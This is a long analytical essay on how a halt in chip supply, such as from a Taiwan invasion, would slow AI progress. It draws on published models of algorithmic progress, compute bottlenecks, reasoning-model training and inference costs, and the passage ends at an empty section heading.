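When the forum post appeared, traders on Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. These odds imply a risk of about 10% a year in 2028 and 2029 if no invasion happens before then. The post's writer, who disclaims expertise on China, thought the 22% was slightly too high. The odds are at least several months old. They probably understate the risk to chip supply, because they may not count a blockade, and other markets gave a higher chance of a limited conflict.

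If an invasion has a 37% chance of happening before 2030 and would stop chip deliveries for three years, the average delay to compute growth is about 13 months. But compute would probably either stay on its old path or fall about three years behind, so a forecaster who adds 13 months to every date will be wrong in both cases.

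## How much less compute slows progress: two calculations

A two-year halt in chip production would leave the world's stock of AI compute at about a sixth of the level it would have reached on trend. AI models might fall less than two years behind, because developers would keep improving their algorithms on the chips they had. Two calculations estimate how much losing compute slows AI progress. One considers a gradual slowdown in compute growth, and the other a company that suddenly loses nine-tenths of its R&D compute. Neither covers a production halt, but the mathematics can be adapted to one.

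### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, observe that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that OpenAI's R&D compute also grew exponentially over roughly the same years. They then derive how time horizons should change if compute grows more slowly.

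They assume that time horizon depends on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is the compute used to train a model and *A* is how efficiently the algorithms use it. Doubling *A* therefore has the same effect as doubling *C*. The time horizon's growth rate is *γ* times the sum of the growth rates of *A* and *C*, where *γ* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

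The growth of *A* follows a law of ideas that economists use for many kinds of research:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*^*λ* / *A*^*b*

Here *E* is the compute used for experiments and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* sets how much more researchers discover when they run more experiments, and is below 1 if parallel experiments partly repeat each other. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, doubling the efficiency of algorithms halves the rate at which the same experiments improve them.

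When *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at the point where the extra experiments exactly make up for the harder ideas. That happens when *A*^*b* grows as fast as *E*^*λ*, so *A* grows at *λ*/*b* times the rate of *E*. If training and experiments keep their shares of R&D compute, *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate *g*, and the time horizon grows at *γ*(1 + *λ*/*b*)*g*. Everything in front of *g* is constant, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon. (These are logarithmic rates, in which half of fourfold annual growth is twofold.)

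The law leaves out researchers, so Whitfill and colleagues also try a version that includes them, using an estimate that OpenAI's headcount grows 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

### A check on two model families

If *γ* is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for any fixed set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share their algorithms and differ mainly in size and compute.

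They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted one slope to all 30 data points. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² of 0.906). Part of the misfit came from Llama, because Meta trained its small and large models on the same amount of text, which wastes some of the compute in the largest. Correcting for this raised R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

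The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the gains level off somewhat at the highest levels. Most of the time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. A bigger limitation is that the test covers only *γ*. It does not test whether developers who run fewer experiments find better algorithms more slowly, a mechanism that accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown.

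### Delays on OpenAI's own spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Projected compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They assumed that after 2030 growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate, and that a dollar would buy more computing each year, as it had since 2018.

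On the old trend, models would complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2029, but on OpenAI's projections they would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years late. The delay is longer because models reach 80% reliability later, so more of the progress happens after compute growth has slowed. For example, if growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would arrive one year late, and one due four years later would arrive four years late.

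The delays would be even longer if each doubling of compute brings less progress than the last. The levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is weak evidence of this. In a version of the forecast that allows for it, AI reaches 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

A chip cutoff would be harsher than this scenario, in which OpenAI keeps adding compute every year. The assumption about prices would also no longer hold, since a dollar would buy less computing once chips were scarce.

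### Has growth been steady?

Newer measurements cast doubt on the first of the two trends. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that on METR's revised set of tasks, the time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. The 95% intervals, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, barely miss overlapping.

Frontier training compute does not seem to have sped up to match. If it didn't, something else made time horizons grow about 50% faster, and their growth is no longer simply proportional to compute growth. If the additional growth had nothing to do with compute, halving compute growth would cut time horizon growth by a third instead of a half. But reasoning models need a lot of compute, so the additional growth could depend on it too, and halving compute growth might still cut time horizon growth by about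 half.

### When compute stops growing

The rule implies that if compute stops growing, time horizons will stop growing too, but only in the very long run. It describes the rate at which progress eventually settles. Whitfill and colleagues say this adjustment takes months while compute is growing fast. It takes far longer after a freeze, so the calculation below solves the law of ideas directly. It is a worked illustration, not a forecast from their paper.

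With *E* fixed, the only thing that changes is the difficulty of finding new ideas. If algorithms were improving at rate *g*₀ when compute froze, then after *t* years they improve at

*g*₀ / (1 + *b* × *g*₀ × *t*)

and their total gain in efficiency is (1 + *b* × *g*₀ × *t*)^(1/*b*). Say algorithms had been tripling in efficiency each year, so that *g*₀ is about 1.1, and *b* is 1. The first frozen year brings a gain of about 2.1 times instead of 3, the second year about 1.5 and the third about 1.3. Progress never stops, but its rate halves in eleven months.

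Neither number is known precisely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes a range of 0.3 to 1 for *b*, which it describes as an educated guess. The table shows how much the results vary.

| Yearly gain before the freeze | *b* | Gain in the first frozen year | Gain over three frozen years | Gain over three years without a freeze |
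|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 | 27 |
| 3 times | 1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 27 |
| 5 times | 0.3 | 3.7 | 20 | 125 |
| 5 times | 1 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 125 |
| 10 times | 0.3 | 5.8 | 42 | 1,000 |
| 10 times | 1 | 3.3 | 7.9 | 1,000 |

The faster algorithms were improving before the freeze, the further they fall behind their old trend, because researchers had been relying on a rapid increase in experiments to maintain that pace as new ideas became harder to find.

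A freeze also stops training compute from growing. For a leading developer whose compute quadruples and whose algorithms triple in efficiency every year, effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year. In the first frozen year it would grow only 2.1-fold, an increase that used to take less than four months. Using the slope from the Llama and Qwen test, the successor to a model with a 10-hour time horizon would reach 14 hours a year later, instead of 31.

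After a two-year freeze, the developer would be 16 to 18 months behind, depending on whether *b* is 0.3 or 1. Even if its algorithms kept tripling in efficiency every year, it would be 13 months behind because its training runs had not grown. By moving chips from other uses, the developer could make its training run 5.6 times larger and recover about eight months, but it would then run fewer experiments, so its algorithms would improve even more slowly.

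The illustration probably exaggerates the effect of a long freeze because it ignores growth in the number of researchers. If that number kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the version of the law that includes researchers implies that algorithmic progress would settle at about 1.35-fold a year instead of slowing indefinitely. The illustration also leaves out AI systems that do research, which could matter far more.

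### Losing nine-tenths of a company's chips

In the second calculation, from 2026, a tenfold cut in a company's R&D compute slows AI takeoff about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Takeoff is the period in which AIs take over AI research and advance to superintelligence. The cut applies equally to experiments, automated researchers and final training runs.

The calculation uses a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the original, which extrapolates METR's time-horizon trend to the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a developer's entire coding staff. In the model, AIs then gradually surpass the best humans in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The forecasters say that only some parameters come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

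Estimating the effect of the cut requires deciding how to count the training a company has already done. Many models multiply all the training compute ever spent by the efficiency of today's algorithms. This causes no problems while compute grows smoothly, but it gives wrong results after a sudden cut. Reducing the total tenfold would imply that the company's best AI instantly becomes much worse, although the company still has it. Leaving the total unchanged would understate the effect of the cut, because each new algorithm would improve old training runs without any new compute. In reality, a company benefits from a new algorithm only after spending compute on training with it. The 2026 calculation therefore applies each algorithm only to compute spent after its discovery.

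Let *Q* be a company's accumulated effective compute, *T* the computing it spends on training each year, and *S* the efficiency of its software. *Q* increases by *T* × *S* a year, so its growth rate is *T* × *S* / *Q*. When *T* falls tenfold, so does the growth rate. The growth rate then partly recovers, because *S* grows faster than *Q* and each year of training adds a larger fraction to *Q*. The recovery ends when *Q* grows as fast as *S*. From then on, AI progress and software progress are both slower than they would have been by the same factor, *N*.

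Software progress slows for two reasons. The company runs fewer experiments, so its research effort falls by a factor *r*. It also needs better software than it otherwise would to reach any given level of capability, because it has less hardware, and the better its software already is, the harder it is to improve. At the same *Q*, a company with a tenth of the training compute that progresses 1/*N* as fast must have software 10/*N* times as efficient. By the law of ideas, this slows it by a further factor of (10/*N*)^*b*. So *N* = *r* × (10/*N*)^*b*, which gives

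*N* = (*r* × 10^*b*)^(1/(1 + *b*))

The AI Futures Project estimates from interviews and surveys of researchers that ten times the experimental compute yields about 2.5 times the research effort. With *r* = 2.5 and *b* = 1, *N* is the square root of 25, or 5. As a check, the company's software is then twice as efficient at each level of capability, which makes new ideas twice as hard to find, and 2.5 × 2 = 5. If ideas hardly get harder to find, *N* is close to *r*, and if they get harder extremely fast, *N* approaches 10.

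METR's range for *b* gives a 3.4- to 5-fold slowdown when *r* is 2.5. Reaching the sixfold median would require *b* to be about 1.7 with *r* still at 2.5, or *r* to be about 3.6 if *b* is 1. If research effort were proportional to experimental compute, *r* would be 10, and the slowdown would be tenfold for any value of *b*. In the simulations, most of the uncertainty came from the current rate of software progress, followed by the effect of experimental compute on research effort. The median slowdown fell to about fivefold when the cut came two years before the Automated Coder.

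In one respect, the calculation understates how much the cut would slow progress, because it treats all AI development as a single continuous training run. Developers sometimes have to start from scratch to use a new design, and this would take much longer for a company left with a tenth of its chips.

### A freeze compared with continued growth

The sixfold figure measures the additional slowdown when a company whose compute and staff are already frozen loses nine-tenths of that compute. A halt in chip production would not cause that loss, so the figure does not estimate the effect of a chip supply shock. The tenfold cut is more like the destruction of most of a company's data centres, or a government taking its chips for other uses.

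Twenty months into a halt, a developer that had expected to quadruple its compute every year would have about a tenth of the compute it had planned for. Even then, the sixfold figure would not apply, because the developer would have kept all its chips. The right comparison would be with a company whose compute had kept growing.

One of the AI Futures Model's builders has compared the model's timelines with and without continued compute growth. With Kokotajlo's preferred settings, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030. If training and experimental compute stop growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039, so progress from then on is about four times slower. The takeoff that follows lasts well over five years instead of 16 months.

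About half of this slowdown comes from training runs that no longer grow, and the rest comes from slower progress in algorithms. The builder estimated that growing experimental compute accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort, and growing staff for the rest. Without new chips, the rate of software progress therefore falls slowly towards 30% of normal, averaging perhaps half of normal over the first 12 years. With software progress halved and no growth in training compute, overall progress is about a quarter as fast as normal.

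A fourfold slowdown over 12 years is much milder than the slowdown in the frozen-compute illustration, where one year's worth of normal progress takes 3.4 to 10 years through algorithms alone and three years' worth takes at least 25. The AI Futures Model shows less delay because it includes growing staff and AIs that do a growing share of the research. The two approaches are closer for a short halt. Software progress slows only gradually in the AI Futures Model, so a two-year freeze would begin with progress at about half speed and leave a developer roughly a year behind by the end.

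The timing of a freeze makes a large difference. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029 instead of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, 2.2 years after the freeze begins, compared with 1.2 years if there were no freeze. By 2029, developers would have two more years' worth of chips and much less progress left to make. Takeoff would still last about four years, compared with 16 months without a freeze. Someone used a similar method to model military strikes that destroy 90% of the leading company's compute and damage the supply chain. In that model, the strikes delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years, but by only six months if they came just before a company finished training it.

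These figures all depend on one family of models, so they don't independently confirm each other. But no shock in these estimates stops progress, and the later a shock comes, the less it delays the point at which AI can do its own research.

### Research that speeds itself up

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude a software-only singularity, which is an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips. If one is possible, a chip shortage might not act as a pause once AI could do most AI research.

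Suppose AIs do all the research, and doubling the efficiency of software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then grows in proportion to *A*, and by the law of ideas, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^*λ* / *A*^*b*. If *b* is greater than *λ*, ideas get harder to find faster than the extra researchers can make up for, and progress slows. If *λ* is greater, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The ratio *λ*/*b* is called the returns to research, and progress speeds up only when it is above 1.

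Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates these returns at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It gives about a 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating, at least initially, after AIs fully automated AI research. In the frozen-compute illustration, returns of 1.2 (with *λ* = 1 and *b* = 0.83) would raise the first year's gain from 2.2 times to 3.4 times, and gains would be larger in later years. But the estimate is based on progress in computer vision, and the range includes many values at which progress would keep slowing.

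Tadepalli argues that a single ratio leaves out a second requirement. More copies of an AI are of little use if it cannot do some research tasks, since humans would still have to do them and would hold up the rest. So AIs must become more efficient to run and also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Tadepalli puts the returns at 1.07 for efficiency (with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the range of tasks (0.60 to 8.22). Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs are too uncertain. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to a singularity, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

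In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to judge whether self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If doubling efficiency again takes twice the research effort, acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research productivity, a threshold of roughly 15% a point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a recent Claude model. Spread over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since February 2025, that is 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true effect further below the threshold, but they expect the effect to increase as AI improves.

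### Why chips might still be the limit

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, so if the number of chips is fixed, a larger research workforce means fewer experiments per researcher. Tadepalli's model leaves this out because it covers only the compute that runs the AI researchers. He says it does not address whether a shortage of compute for experiments or training could prevent a singularity. His 49% therefore probably overstates how often progress would accelerate during a chip cutoff.

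The limit is less serious if thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, compute eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. In that case, a singularity would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

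Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period in which compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to cheaper compute by using a lot more of it per researcher, the two are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. But frontier models also grew enormously, so a near-frontier experiment needed far more compute in 2024 than in 2014. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of such experiments a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

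The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training. Since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, that ratio was probably badly wrong for at least that year. They acknowledge that such an error would most distort the estimate based on frontier experiments.

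Forecasters' assumptions mostly favour a limit on how far AI progress can go without more chips. In METR's model, AIs automate a growing share of research but never all of it. Even with the most favourable values in its ranges, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about 18% but makes further improvements 23% harder, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would always slow down. METR chose these assumptions to be conservative, and its model leaves out superhuman research taste. In the AI Futures Model, more coding labour can raise research effort at most 15-fold before experiments become a hard limit. A singularity is still possible if AIs' research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The model's results range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until more compute arrives.

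A test described by Cunningham and colleagues provides some direct evidence that AI agents run out of ideas quickly. The agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run brought almost nothing further, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. Training a small model is a narrow task, though, and better agents could keep finding improvements at higher levels of spending.

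### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

Another reason to expect chips to be the limit is that some algorithms show their full value only at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce an estimate that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements one at a time from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

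Most of the missing gain seems to have come from changes that help more as models grow. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older design it replaced at one level of performance, and 29 times as efficient at a higher level that needed more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that switching to Transformers and better balancing model size with training data together produced 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

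If they are right, some of what looks like algorithmic progress was really a benefit of growing compute, and that benefit would end if compute were frozen. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If *T* is fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until *A* reaches *T*. Further improvements to algorithms then have no effect until more chips arrive.

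But frontier developers' compute would stop growing at a level that is already very large. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), if algorithmic progress depends on scale, the gain from better algorithms at a fixed training budget depends on the budget's size. A new algorithm that works best on huge training runs could still help a developer with a million accelerators, although it would do little for a university.

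Researchers would also change what they work on. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have found algorithms suited to large scale because developers kept expecting more compute. With a fixed supply, developers would have more reason to look for methods that get the most out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The AI Futures forecasters similarly expect that AI companies with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments, a shift their model does not include. Either change would make a long freeze slow progress less than the calculations imply, though a short freeze might end before researchers had made the switch.

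Better data could narrow the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues propose that developers randomly give some research teams more compute and others more staff, then compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

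## Progress on fixed hardware: reasoning models and better algorithms

Reasoning models are the best recent example of a new method raising capability without a much larger training run. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. If developers could keep making discoveries like that on the chips they already have, a supply shock would slow them less than estimated above. But reasoning models use much more compute per answer, and developers improved on o1 partly by scaling up a kind of training that had needed little compute only because it started small.

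### Learning from answers that a program can check

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model tries a problem many times, a program checks its answers, and training makes the reasoning behind the correct ones more likely. Mathematics and coding suit this method best, because a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code to see whether it works.

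Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied both stages in small models that play chess. The models learned from human games and from examples of how to explore possible moves, then practised on puzzles, where they earned a reward only if they found every move of a solution. A language model with no earlier training would almost never earn a reward on hard problems, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. This is why developers start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model.

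The training also teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. Every token takes chip time, so longer reasoning uses more of it. Researchers call this inference scaling. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the ordinary model it probably came from. At the same answer length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its gain came from making good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

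### Why the first gains were cheap

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o to a new method rather than to much more training compute. Gundlach and colleagues report that Epoch AI estimated the change was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though answering queries costs much more.

OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek has said more about R1, which scored about as well on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining the underlying model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the figure for a sister model, R1-Zero, much lower, at 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or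 3.75% of pretraining. H800s running at full 16-bit speed would perform only 3.6 × 10^23 operations in that time, and chips doing reinforcement learning run far below full speed. So if the two models needed similar amounts of training, Epoch AI's estimate is several times too high.

By either figure, the new stage cost little compared with pretraining. It still improved performance greatly because each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added roughly the same gain, and the first few increases cost very little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on this stage instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains.

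If chip deliveries had stopped in the summer of 2024, OpenAI could almost certainly still have trained o1, because it already had a strong pretrained model and had reportedly been working on reasoning since 2023. Offering o1 to many users and then improving on it quickly would have been harder.

### When the cheap phase ends

OpenAI announced o3 about three months after releasing o1 and released it in April 2025. o3 used ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. At that pace, Epoch AI expected the compute used for reinforcement learning to catch up with that of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year.

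The table shows how much another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise a developer's total training compute. The last column gives how long training compute would normally take to grow by that much.

| Reinforcement learning before the increase, as a share of pretraining | Increase in total training compute | Time at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 3 weeks |
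| 10% | 1.8 times | 5 months |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 8 months |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 15 months |

Some developers have reached the last row of the table. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the model's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as its pretraining. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. The clearest published figure from 2026 comes from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports a 20-fold increase in reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model, which brought the compute used after pretraining above that used for pretraining. If nearly all of the compute used after pretraining went to reinforcement learning, the increase roughly doubled total training compute. Another 20-fold increase would multiply the total by more than ten. Cursor's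 model may be much smaller than those of the leading developers, who keep their figures secret.

These shares may understate how much chip time reinforcement learning takes. Much of that time goes to generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pretraining. At the midpoints, a run with the same number of operations in each stage would use two-thirds of its chip time on reinforcement learning.

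The phase in which gains took little compute does end, but progress did not visibly stop with it. The frontier was still rising at its faster rate on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2025, four months after Grok 4. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that OpenAI therefore made 18 months of gains through later training alone. If that is right, a developer can make large gains without a larger pretraining run. But OpenAI's chip fleet was quadrupling every year, so it could do more reinforcement learning, run more experiments and serve more customers at the same time.

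With a fixed number of chips, a developer could skip pretraining and give all its training compute to reinforcement learning on an existing model. If it had been splitting compute equally between the two, this would only double the reinforcement learning. There may also be a limit to what a given pretrained model can learn this way. Shen and colleagues found that chess models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of puzzles the models solved at the first attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts. More pretraining was often a better use of compute for raising that second share.

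This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made the models more reliable at puzzles they could already sometimes solve. But on the hardest puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that they had almost never chosen before. The largest of these models had a billion parameters, so the balance could be different at the frontier. Still, Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a coding model with better pretraining also did better after reinforcement learning.

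### Longer answers on the same chips

Inference scaling can raise performance without new training, but it takes chips away from other work. Suppose a developer's customer-serving chips can generate 100 million tokens a second, or 8.6 trillion a day. If each user asks for ten 1,000-token answers a day, the developer can serve 864 million users. If answers become ten times as long, it can serve only 86 million.

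If the developer had split its fleet evenly between customers and R&D, moving every research chip to serving customers would raise the number of users to only 173 million. With those extra chips, it could instead keep all 864 million users and give them the longer reasoning for one answer in nine. The real loss would probably be greater, because the model processes each new token in relation to all the earlier ones, so long answers take more compute per token.

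In a cutoff, developers could free many chips by giving most customers a weaker model. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million AI agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that a shortage will push everyday users towards smaller models, while those who need the best pay more for it. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens was already growing much faster than supply in June 2026.

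Research has the same problem, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating attempts. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training generated about 2 trillion tokens. A research fleet that could generate 20 trillion tokens a month could run ten experiments of that size each month, but only one if researchers wanted to train on harder tasks that needed attempts ten times as long.

Coding agents run on the same research chips as experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so at first the agents took little compute from experiments, but further growth on a fixed fleet could take a great deal.

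### Do inference costs persist?

Ord argues that longer answers will have to provide most of the future gains from reasoning, because reinforcement learning scales poorly. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. When the model used 100 times as much computing to answer, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

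A later OpenAI chart supports this, showing that across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 26% to 88%. Ord also finds that o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same performance, so a tenfold increase in training improved performance about as much as a threefold increase in answer length. The step from o3 to GPT-5 looks similar, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not said how much more training GPT-5 had.

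A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for longer answers every time the model is used, so Ord expects the cost of using the best models to remain a burden. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he says that other ways of spending compute also bring steady gains only from exponentially growing inputs, and that this growth cannot continue forever.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the gain from reasoning models comes from longer answers, but disputes that the added cost lasts. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score. Because each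 token was more expensive, the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months.

Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold estimate, because it comes from a few points on charts without absolute numbers. In an experiment Epoch cites, a newer method of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as a standard one. If OpenAI's gain from each tenfold increase doubled, the same improvement would take 100 times the compute instead of 10,000 times. The experiment was far smaller than o1's training, so it shows only that better methods can matter a great deal.

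The part of the fall in cost that comes from better chips would stop in a chip cutoff. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) that leaves out falling hardware prices and puts the improvement from algorithms at about threefold a year. At that rate, a task that takes ten times too much chip time to offer widely would become practical after about 25 months without any new chips. At Epoch AI's rates, it would take 12 to 17 months.

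Even the threefold rate might not last. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a more capable one. At the start of a cutoff, developers could distil the large models they already had. Later they would need better large models to copy, and those would arrive more slowly.

Longer answers also don't always mean worse value. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that models use more tokens partly because they now do bigger jobs. Redwood calculates that on tasks where they succeed half the time, frontier models cost about 3% as much as a human, a share that has not risen. Even if each success took two attempts, the price of computing could rise more than 15-fold before a human became cheaper, leaving aside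 the cost of checking the work. Many businesses would therefore keep bidding for scarce chips.

Epoch AI's reply holds up fairly well for abilities that models already have, because these would keep getting cheaper to run on fixed hardware. Ord's concern applies more to new abilities at the frontier, which usually cost the most when they first appear. Developers would have no new chips to run them on.

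### How fast algorithms improve

Reasoning models are one large improvement among many. Researchers usually measure the overall rate of improvement by how much less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, collects the main estimates, including one from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, and one by Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

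| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher (2025) | 16 times (median) | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |
| Ho's overall guess (2026) | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide because data are scarce. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy after a few years. Small samples can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that algorithms become 244 million times as efficient in a year.

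The estimates also measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, so it misses the gains from reasoning, which Ho's overall guess includes. His *Rosetta Stone* estimate comes from benchmark scores, which can exaggerate progress if developers train specifically for the tests. It also depends on the statistical method, and two alternative methods give estimates of 10 and 20 times a year. Ho had to simplify in both studies, and in one he assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. According to one criticism, this could have made progress look up to nine times as fast as it was.

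Scher's figure is high partly because it measures catch-up, or how much less compute later models needed to match a given level of capability. Those models can learn from the ones that reached that level first. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and used 3% of the compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A developer at the frontier has no better model to distill from, so distillation alone would not take it beyond its own best model.

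The relevant measure for a chip cutoff is how much frontier models could improve each year without more training compute. Catch-up estimates overstate this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b offers a closer comparison because it used about the same training compute as the much older GPT-3 and did substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. This implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Even these gains came while developers had more and more compute for experiments. In the frozen-compute illustration above, the rows that start from 3 or 5 times a year therefore seem more realistic than those that start from 10.

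### Gains that need a larger scale

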